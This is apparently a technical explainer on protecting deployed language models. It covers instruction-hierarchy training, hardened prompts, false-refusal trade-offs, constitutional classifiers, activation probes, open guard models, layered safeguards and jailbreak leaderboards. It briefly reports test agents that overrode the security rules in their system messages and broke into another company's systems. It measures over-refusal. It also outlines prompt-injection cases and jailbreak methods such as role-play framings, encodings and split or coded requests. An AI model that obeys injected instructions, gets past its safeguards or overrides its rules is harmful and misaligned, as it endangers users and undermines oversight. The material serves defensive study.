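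*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler kind of example. The system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of XML tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right response is the user's message, unchanged, inside the tags, and the wrong one is the system message with its case swapped. The model has to treat the lower-ranking instruction as text to work on, which is also how it should treat an injection in an email. Chen and colleagues generated 9,544 such pairs, used code to compute both responses, and trained two small open models to prefer the right one.

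Both kinds of training carried over to tasks that looked quite different. The retrained GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction 94.1% of the time on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack it, with a bounty for success. A single attacker working on one type of task succeeded in 36.2% of cases against the original model, after an average of 33 attempts per case, and in 11.7% against the retrained one, after an average of 52. Adding a second model to check the responses lowered the retrained model's rate to 7.1%. About 14 people attacked each type of task, so the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be higher than these rates.

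Chen and colleagues measured a model's performance when instructions conflicted as a percentage of its performance on the same task without a conflict. Averaged over four benchmarks, this percentage rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it, while average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. The researchers did not test adaptive attacks, so their result mainly shows that training on examples that look nothing like an attack can improve how a model ranks its instructions.

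Models still rank users above tools less reliably than they rank the system prompt above users. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of scenarios, but followed the user's task over instructions in tool output in only 69.6%. Because models give the labels limited weight, as Ye and colleagues found, some researchers change how the model represents its input. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes one such method, Instructional Segment Embedding, which adds a learned signal to every token to mark its source.

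### When the user wants the agent to follow a document

Suppose an employee of the shop tells the agent to process a return by following the steps in a file. The file reaches the model as tool output, which ranks lowest, but the agent can't do the task if it ignores the steps. The sensible interpretation is that the employee has given the file some of their authority. The agent should look up the order and email a label because the employee asked it to, but the shop's refund limit still applies whatever the file says.

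Suppose an attacker has added a step to the file that sends the customer list to an outside address. If no higher instruction mentions customer lists, the step conflicts with nothing, so an agent following the formal rule would carry it out. Ordinary injections can exploit the same gap, because an instruction to send an extra email doesn't conflict with the user's request for a summary. McCauley and colleagues close the gap in their benchmark with a stricter rule, under which the agent can use tool output as information but not as a source of new instructions. Applying that rule to the employee's file would block the theft, but it would also block the legitimate steps.

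The agent has to judge which steps the employee meant to authorise. It can't use roles to decide, because the legitimate steps and the planted one have the same label. In one of Chen and colleagues' test cases, a user asks for an analysis of a code repository whose README file tells the agent to run an installer. The model tried to run the installer before training, but after training it summarised the repository and asked the user first. Asking is a good response to an unexpected step, but an agent that asks about every step saves the employee little work.

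*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving each passage a numerical privilege level, which the software around the model can set according to the passage's source. The shop could then rank its own procedures above a file that a customer uploaded. This would help when the whole file is either trustworthy or not, but not if an attacker had edited a trusted file. The model also still has to follow the privilege levels.

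Agents can also mistakenly act as if they have been given authority. Chen and colleagues cite the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test in 2026, some of which treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

### What a hardened system prompt can do

Hardening a system prompt means stating precisely what the bot is for, what it must not do, and how it should treat attempts to change its rules. This works well for keeping a bot on topic and polite. In *IH-Benchmark*, models stayed on an allowed topic in 97.1% of scenarios where the user tried to lead them off it, and obeyed a ban on disparagement in 96.4%.

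Stronger wording also prevents many failures. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses such as one telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance with the rule rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when users directly asked for something that conflicted with it. A detailed warning about injections raised compliance from 63.4% to 76.2% when the conflicting instructions came from tool output, but the gains varied widely by model. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports that stating the hierarchy in the prompt made little difference on an older benchmark. The shop therefore has to test the wording on the model it uses.

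Position can matter as much as wording. When Shi and colleagues put their warning after the untrusted text, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in 10.8% of calendar conversations. The rate fell to 6.2% when they added the same warning to the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. Other defences that added explanations or markers to the prompt were much less effective. But the warning prohibited revealing any private information, so it would also block a user who wants to send their passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues think it probably works better in their simple test than against more complex attacks.

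A hardened prompt is still not a security boundary, which is a control that holds whatever the attacker writes. The model predicts its response from the text of both the rule and the attack, and the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues defeated the prompting defences they tested. The shop should keep secrets out of its system prompt and enforce anything important outside the prompt. In *IH-Benchmark*, models obeyed a ban on using any tools in only 53.2% of scenarios, so if the bot shouldn't issue refunds, the shop should not give it the refund function.

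### The cost in false refusals

A model may refuse more attacks because it recognizes them better or because it refuses more requests of every kind. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and let z convert a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The quantity d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures its bias against refusing.

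They tested 13 models on the same requests with different system prompts. As the prompts became more explicit and told the model what to do when unsure, average c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with these average values would go from refusing about 75% of unsafe requests to about 80%, and from refusing 4.6% of safe ones to 5.8%. The safe requests in the test were chosen to look sensitive, so a shop's ordinary questions should be refused less often. The choice of model affected d′ far more than the type of prompt did, so a deployer who needs fewer errors of both kinds should compare models before rewriting the prompt. The evidence is limited for the three proprietary models, which answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

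Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. A model can learn to refuse whenever it sees the word "password", which blocks attempts to steal one but also fails a user who asks for a password that isn't secret. *IH-Challenge* therefore includes harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, and counts refusing them as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model's robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its score for avoiding false refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with these tasks included, the retrained model got somewhat worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, although its science and maths scores held up.

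### Why training can't guarantee resistance to new attacks

Training reduces the average failure rate on the attacks that the developer's methods produce, but security depends on the worst input an attacker can find, which may be of a kind the training never included. Shi and colleagues used the same three search methods for training and testing, and say they can't quantify the protection against other methods. Formal guarantees for the worst case exist only for small models in toy settings.

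Guo and colleagues tested the limits of their training by freezing the retrained model and training an attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first but got steadily better. A monitor on the model's output slowed the attacker's progress, which is a reason to combine training with other safeguards. OpenAI doesn't expect prompt injection to ever be fully solved, and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. That is worthwhile, but it doesn't justify giving an agent unlimited access to the refund account.

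### What to ask the supplier

The shop should first ask the supplier which ranks the model has learned and how to label retrieved documents, tool results and text that a user pasted. The supplier should also say what the model does when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a document.

The supplier should then provide attack success rates for the exact version on sale, with and without its own safeguards, and say whether each rate is per attempt or per scenario. The most useful results come from adaptive attackers who used methods and tools absent from training. False refusal rates should come from the same version and settings.

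Finally, the shop needs to know how to report a successful attack, how quickly the supplier usually retrains or adds a safeguard in response, and whether the supplier gives notice before changing the model. Retraining can change how the bot treats honest customers, so the shop should ask to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

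## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Even a well-trained model will answer some harmful requests, so developers and deployers often add a classifier, a separate model used to decide whether to block a request or an answer. An input classifier reads the request before the main model answers it. An output classifier reads only the answer, often while the main model is still writing it. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

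An attack that changes how the main model answers can remove its refusals, but it still has to get past the classifier, which is a separate model with a single task. The developer can also retrain the classifier without changing how the main model answers honest customers. But classifiers read text that the attacker controls, and the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested with adaptive attacks mostly failed.

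Most classifiers produce a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests.

### From a written constitution to training data

A classifier needs many examples of harmful and harmless text to learn from, but real examples of the worst requests are scarce. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic generates training examples from a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while the blocked list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list is essential for limiting false refusals because it is used to generate harmless examples on the same subject.

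The constitution becomes training data in four steps:

1. A model trained to help without ever refusing writes requests that cover every category on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software and other models translate the examples, paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreak techniques. A further model writes new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
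4. The developer adds a pool of ordinary harmless text and fine-tunes a language model to tell the two kinds apart.

If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new data. The developer also trains the output classifier to predict from each partial answer whether the full answer will be harmful, so the system can stop the answer at any token.

Sharma and colleagues built a prototype to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it and estimate that about 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for use in a product. A revised version, with a longer list of allowed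 content and a smaller underlying model, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, though it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The human testers had attacked only the prototype, so the paper's evidence for the revised version is weaker. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, produced one universal jailbreak against this first generation.

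### Judging an answer together with its conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a successor that Anthropic built in three stages. The first stage dealt with a weakness in using separate input and output classifiers. An attacker can scatter a harmful request across a long, otherwise innocent input so that the input classifier misses it. The attacker can also get the model to answer in coded language, which looks harmless to an output classifier that hasn't seen the message setting up the code.

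Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, one of these attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The team solved this by replacing both classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then checks the growing answer in batches of tokens, each time using the whole conversation as context. The team did not need a new training method, because its existing input classifier also worked well as an exchange classifier. But this classifier was larger than the old output classifier, and the safeguards now take 50% more compute to run.

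### A cheap first stage

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running a compute-heavy classifier on every exchange wastes compute. A cascade runs a lightweight classifier on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a compute-heavy one. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, because it never blocks an exchange itself.

If the first stage uses a fraction *a* of the second stage's compute per request and escalates a share *e* of traffic, the cascade uses *a* + *e* times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. For example, if the first stage uses 2% as much compute as the second and escalates 0.5% of traffic, the total is 2.5%, and four-fifths of it comes from the first stage.

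The saving comes with more missed attacks, because the second stage checks only what the first stage escalates. If the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second blocks 97% of those, the cascade blocks about 95%.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic to it. Together with a newer underlying model and more efficient software, the cascade reduced compute to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier used. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, so the next saving had to come from there.

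### Adding a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The main model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

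Anthropic's linear probe computes a score z = W·ψ + b at each token, where ψ is the activations from all the model's layers, W is a set of learned weights, and b is a constant. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token could not cause an alarm.

Training such a probe is difficult because the label applies to the whole exchange, while the probe scores every token. If two exchanges began with the same harmless paragraph and only one turned harmful, a probe trained with every token counted equally would learn to give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. The team therefore weighted each token's error in proportion to exp(z̄/τ), where z̄ is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Tokens that look harmless then count for little, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, which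 suits a system in which a single alarm can stop an answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had earlier tried to break the safeguards, the probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The probe and the classifier also agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, so combining them corrected more mistakes than combining two classifiers.

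In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to the separate classifier. The system then decides using a combined score, 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe's own compute is counted as zero, the formula puts the system's compute at 5.5% of the second stage's, compared with about 43% for the first cascade. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. The reduction is about 40-fold compared with the original exchange classifier, although some of that comes from the newer model and better software.

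### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

Cunningham and colleagues gave paid attackers eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, a model wrote a marking scheme based on answers from a model without safeguards. An attacker's answer counted if it scored at least half as many marks as the unguarded model's answers. The team called a jailbreak high-risk if it produced such answers to more than five questions, and universal if it did so for all eight.

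The requirement to answer every question reflects how the team expects harm to occur. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, he would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But real steps are not independent, and half the detail on six questions could still help someone who already knows the rest.

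The final system faced about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. The attackers found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to develop, and no universal one. The table compares it with the earlier designs, with computing cost relative to the team's version of the 2025 system:

| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
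| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence for reduced computation is stronger than the evidence for greater robustness. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed half the questions and the bounty rules before testing the last two systems. Researchers have published automated attacks on such classifiers. Experts outside the bounty programme also used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had no probe.

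The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic, in December 2025. It counts every exchange the system flagged, including any real attacks, so the false refusal rate was at most 0.05%. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But the team's rebuilt version of that first design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not depend on exchange classifiers or probes.

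### Why most blocks can be mistakes

If attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate classifier will block more honest users than attackers. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its classifier detects 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges. Each day it would block about 95 attacks and 5,000 harmless exchanges.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
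|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless exchanges | about 5,000 | about 9,995,000 |

Only about one block in 54 stops an attack. Detecting every attack would add five correct blocks, while halving the false-block rate would prevent 2,500 false blocks. Even at a tenth of the original false-block rate, false blocks would outnumber correct ones by about five to one.

The classifier can still be useful. Interrupting 5,000 of 10 million conversations may be acceptable if the attacks could lead to mass casualties. But a single block is poor evidence that someone is an attacker, so the service shouldn't close an account because of it. Repeated blocks are better evidence but not conclusive, because a chemistry teacher may trigger many false blocks in a week even though most customers will never see one.

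### Where classifiers fall short

Anthropic's results apply to a few kinds of weapons. Training on that constitution doesn't teach a classifier to detect refund fraud, and the classifier may let a phishing email through. A developer could write a broader constitution, but the line between harmful and harmless requests is much less clear in many other subjects.

In cybersecurity, for example, requests for help with an attack closely resemble valuable requests for help with defence, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The same question may come from a security engineer or a thief, and the text may not show which. Weapons classifiers have a milder form of this problem. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false refusals on chemistry questions, and Anthropic's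 probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the company's separate classifiers did.

Attackers can also split a harmful task into parts that are harmless on their own, as some testers of the 2025 prototype tried to do. If each part really is harmless, a classifier that sees one conversation at a time has no basis for blocking it. Detecting the plan requires connecting conversations, possibly across several accounts.

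The last problem is distribution shift, where a classifier is used on text that differs from its training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging over a long document can dilute a short harmful passage, so one of their new designs uses the highest-scoring token instead. Their cascade allows exchanges with low probe scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends only the rest to a full language model. It used the language model less than 10% of the time and still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini, but the improvements did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

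Ordinary tests can overstate how well a classifier handles prompts from new sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts and measured each probe's AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left one whole collection out of training at a time and tested the probe on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

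The probes had partly learned which collection a prompt came from. Many collections contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the formatting. Standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training data didn't close the gap. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, but the experiment is easy for others to repeat because the code and most of the collections are public.

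### Guard models a deployer can run

Anthropic and Google run these systems around their own models, and other companies can't install them. A deployer can instead download an open guard model, which is a classifier with published weights, and run it on its own servers. The guard model can screen requests, answers or both, and the main model can come from any supplier.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 screening systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers sells guard models. They used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and a similar set of answers, all chosen to be clear cases. These are the results for open guard models:

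| Guard model | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful answers detected | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 92.9% | 0.3% | 94.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 92.7% | 0.7% | 92.8% | 0.7% |
| WildGuard | 92.5% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
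| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 87.6% | 0.1% | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

Larger classifiers don't always detect more. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, detected far more than Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion. Detection also depends on settings, because Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the table counts "controversial" as harmful. If it counted "controversial" as safe, the 8B model's detection of harmful requests would fall to 82.3%. Results also vary by subject. On scams, phishing and other manipulation, which a shop might care about most, Qwen3Guard 8B detected 93% of requests and Llama Guard 4 detected half.

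*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) ranks the models in a broadly similar order, with Qwen3Guard 8B above Nemotron and the Llama Guard models lower. It places YuFeng-XGuard 8B, which Waibl and colleagues did not test, above them all. The paper introduces a competing guard model, so its agreement with an independent test is more useful than its exact scores.

A shop may also want to block things that no standard list covers, such as attempts to obtain another customer's order details. According to *TRACE* (2026), YuFeng-XGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard let the deployer define categories and also explain their verdicts. Nemotron accepts custom categories but doesn't explain its verdicts, while Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 do neither. Explanations would help the shop's staff review blocked conversations.

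Jailbreaks are harder to detect than plain harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues tested five specialised attack detectors on them, and all five also flagged more than a quarter of harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak. The open detector PIGuard caught 72.7% of the jailbreaks but flagged 58.5% of those harmless requests. Meta's small Prompt Guard 2 detectors caught about half of the jailbreaks or fewer. These detectors seem to react more to the form of a jailbreak than to the request inside it. A shop might accept this if it sees no good reason for customers to write that way, but a service for novelists could not.

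General-purpose language models did better when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. The open model gpt-oss-120b caught 88.2% of jailbreaks and flagged 14.7% of the harmless lookalikes. However, it took about 2.5 seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.2 for PIGuard. The effect of the question's wording was hard to predict. On plain harmful requests, the shortest instruction worked best for two of four models, while a longer one improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by ten percentage points.

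The specialised detectors did better than the general-purpose models at detecting prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections and flagged only 0.3% of harmless prompts, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. However, the researchers had asked the general-purpose models to look for harm, not injected instructions, which put them at a disadvantage. The attacks were also static, and PIGuard did far worse against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks.

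Cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor for a small deployer. On a rented data-centre chip, Qwen3Guard 8B took about 0.19 seconds per request and cost about $0.13 per thousand requests, or less than a cent per thousand when it processed them in batches. Even without batching, 10,000 requests a day would cost about $1.30 a day.

False blocks are the bigger uncertainty. The test measured a rate of 0.0%, but it used only 300 harmless requests and no borderline ones. At 95% confidence, the true rate for requests like these could be as high as 1.3%, so a shop with 10,000 requests a day could wrongly block up to 130 of them. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, the shop would have to run about 6,000 of its own harmless requests through the guard model without any false blocks.

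## Combining safeguards and repairing them after release

Defence in depth means placing several safeguards between an attacker and the harm, so that an attack must get past all of them. A developer might train its model to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers with classifiers, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. Attackers keep finding new methods after release, so the developer also has to find and repair the safeguards that fail.

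### When layers fail together

The usual argument for adding layers assumes that they fail independently. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. The general rule makes no such assumption:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks when tested alone. If the second misses 60% of the attacks that the first missed, 6% get through, which is six times the 1% expected if the layers failed independently. Further layers of this kind add little. If each misses 60% of what reaches it, three layers let 3.6% through, and it takes six to get below 1%.

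Layers fail together when they share a weakness. Two filters trained on the same collection of attacks tend to have the same gaps, and an unusual encoding may confuse every filter that reads only text. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares layered safeguards to a plane that can land safely after one engine fails. The comparison holds only when the layers fail separately, because running out of fuel would stop both engines.

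Layers that use different evidence, such as Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a text classifier, should share fewer weaknesses. A refund limit in the shop's payment software is even more independent because it doesn't read the attacker's text.

Independent layers still protect poorly if each one is weak. In the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, adding the PIGuard filter cut the search attack's success by 29% to 35%, whether the model behind it was easy to attack or fairly resistant. Independent layers should produce roughly this kind of consistent reduction, but the filter still missed about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded without it.

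An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a request can work on defeating one layer at a time. Using the same refusal message for every layer hides this information, but it also keeps honest users from learning why they were refused. When a classifier blocks a request to its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

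Each layer adds its own false refusals, so six filters that each wrongly block 0.5% of honest requests could together block up to 3%. Before adding another layer, the shop should run the same attacks through each layer with the others switched off. It should then compare how many attacks get past both layers, which can't be worked out from their separate miss rates.

### Four models under the same attacks

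Developers mostly test their own safeguards, using their own methods. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard, which tests models from different companies against the same attacks.

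Timm and colleagues broke publicly known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their flaws, assembled another 500. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half openly stated a harmful aim, and the rest were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever reason the user gave.

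Running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the team used three stages:

1. It tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests in that domain, again requiring success on half.
3. It ran the remaining jailbreaks on all 72 requests and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

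Three automated judges scored whether an answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the expected harmful content. An attack counted as a success only if the answer passed all three. On 600 responses that people had also labelled, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The counts below are therefore more likely too low than too high, although the team didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

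| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert red-teamer's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, even though the red-teamer hadn't tailored them to any particular model. Someone with that skill would barely need to search for one that works.

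*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's public summary, states that $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every domain. In the technical report, however, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the 1,500 jailbreaks was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology. FAR.AI also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success, accounting for near-duplicate jailbreaks. By that estimate, breaking Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in each of the four domains other than biology.

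Grok's results also show that a repair can be limited to one domain. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar number of universal jailbreaks or more.

The $14,000 figure depends on how long FAR.AI searched. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, a success rate above about 0.3% is unlikely, at 95% confidence. An attacker searching the same way should expect to need hundreds of attempts, and FAR.AI converted that effort into dollars. If it had tried more jailbreaks without success, the figure would have been higher for the same models. The figure also excludes adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because of their cost but consider particularly effective against the best-defended models.

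*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that held, to help with cyberattacks by 3 August 2026, about three weeks after FAR.AI tested it. Gleave heads FAR.AI and helped write the leaderboard's technical report. Later models have similar trouble. Gray Swan, in a tracker launched in December 2026, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

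Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible, but the four companies' models differ in many other ways, and the test didn't measure each layer's contribution by switching layers off one at a time. A clearer lesson is that strong safeguards on one model do little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from another company's less protected model.

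### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI also turned its attacks into a requirement, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets version 1.0 if no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard covers four groups of building blocks:

- 23 core strategies, which are framings that carry the harmful request, such as a role-play or an unfinished document.
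- 21 augmentations, which make a framing more persuasive, for example with a false claim of authority.
- 17 transformations, which change the form of the request by translating it, encoding it or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first response, such as a request for more detail.

The standard also covers more than 100 million combinations of these. A developer can't test them all but can sample them automatically, as FAR.AI did. Failing the standard shows that attackers can break the model with low-effort methods that competitors already resist, but passing doesn't show that the model is secure.

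The standard specifies attacks and leaves the choice of defences to the developer. Timm and colleagues make five recommendations for meeting it:

1. Monitor the model's reasoning, which may reveal a harmful answer even when the answer itself is in code.
2. Monitor the model's activations with probes or similar classifiers.
3. Use independent input and output filters that can read common encodings and text in images, and that take the whole conversation into account.
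4. Train the model to keep system and developer instructions above anything the user writes.
5. Test combinations of jailbreaks, and turn each newly found one into a template for later tests.

The monitors and filters examine different evidence, so they should share fewer gaps than several text filters would. A deployer that rents a model can't install the first two itself, but it can ask the supplier whether they are in place.

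### Watching accounts over time

A classifier that judges each exchange separately misses evidence in the user's history. Attackers usually fail many times before they succeed, and someone who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts leaves those parts in the same history. A company has to keep logs to use this evidence. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data for Claude Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* acknowledges that this requirement has real drawbacks with customers. Stored conversations can also be stolen, so a company needs to restrict access to them and delete them on time.

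An account's history can help distinguish attackers from honest customers. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and catches 95% of attack attempts. An honest customer with 600 exchanges in a month can expect 0.3 false flags, and if the flags are independent, the chance of three or more is about 0.4%. An attacker who makes 600 attempts would collect about 570 flags.

With a million customers, a threshold of three flags would still pick out about 3,600 honest ones. Raising the threshold to ten would clear nearly all of them, but not a chemistry teacher who averages 15 flags a month because 2.5% of their questions look suspicious. One person's false flags tend to have the same source, just as failures in different layers can share a cause. The company should have someone read the flagged exchanges before it closes an account.

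Rate limits slow down an attacker's search. In tests of Anthropic's newest classifiers, attackers found one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At 100 attempts a day, one account would need more than five years to make that many, but 100 accounts would need about 20 days. A skilled attacker may also need far fewer attempts than average. Limiting how many blocked requests an account can make, rather than its total requests, slows attackers while affecting few honest customers.

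Rate limits are therefore only as good as the company's ability to stop one person from opening many accounts. Identity checks help with this, and they also let a company offer risky capabilities to people with a legitimate need. Penetration testers, for example, break into systems with the owner's permission, and their requests look just like an intruder's. Anthropic expects to keep blocking this kind of work on Fable 5 until it can better restrict such work to known, legitimate users.

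The shop can apply the same practices on a smaller scale. Its bot could pass a customer to staff after three blocked refund requests, and the shop could limit refunds per order and per payment card as well as per account. Emails from strangers have no account history, so the shop should log which message the model read before each refund request.

### Turning a new attack into a rule

New attacks come to a company's attention through its own logs, published research and bug bounties. The company then has to block the new method without blocking honest customers. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, describe how Cisco does this, borrowing from the way antivirus companies respond to new malware:

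1. Every night, software collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports, and ranks them by priority.
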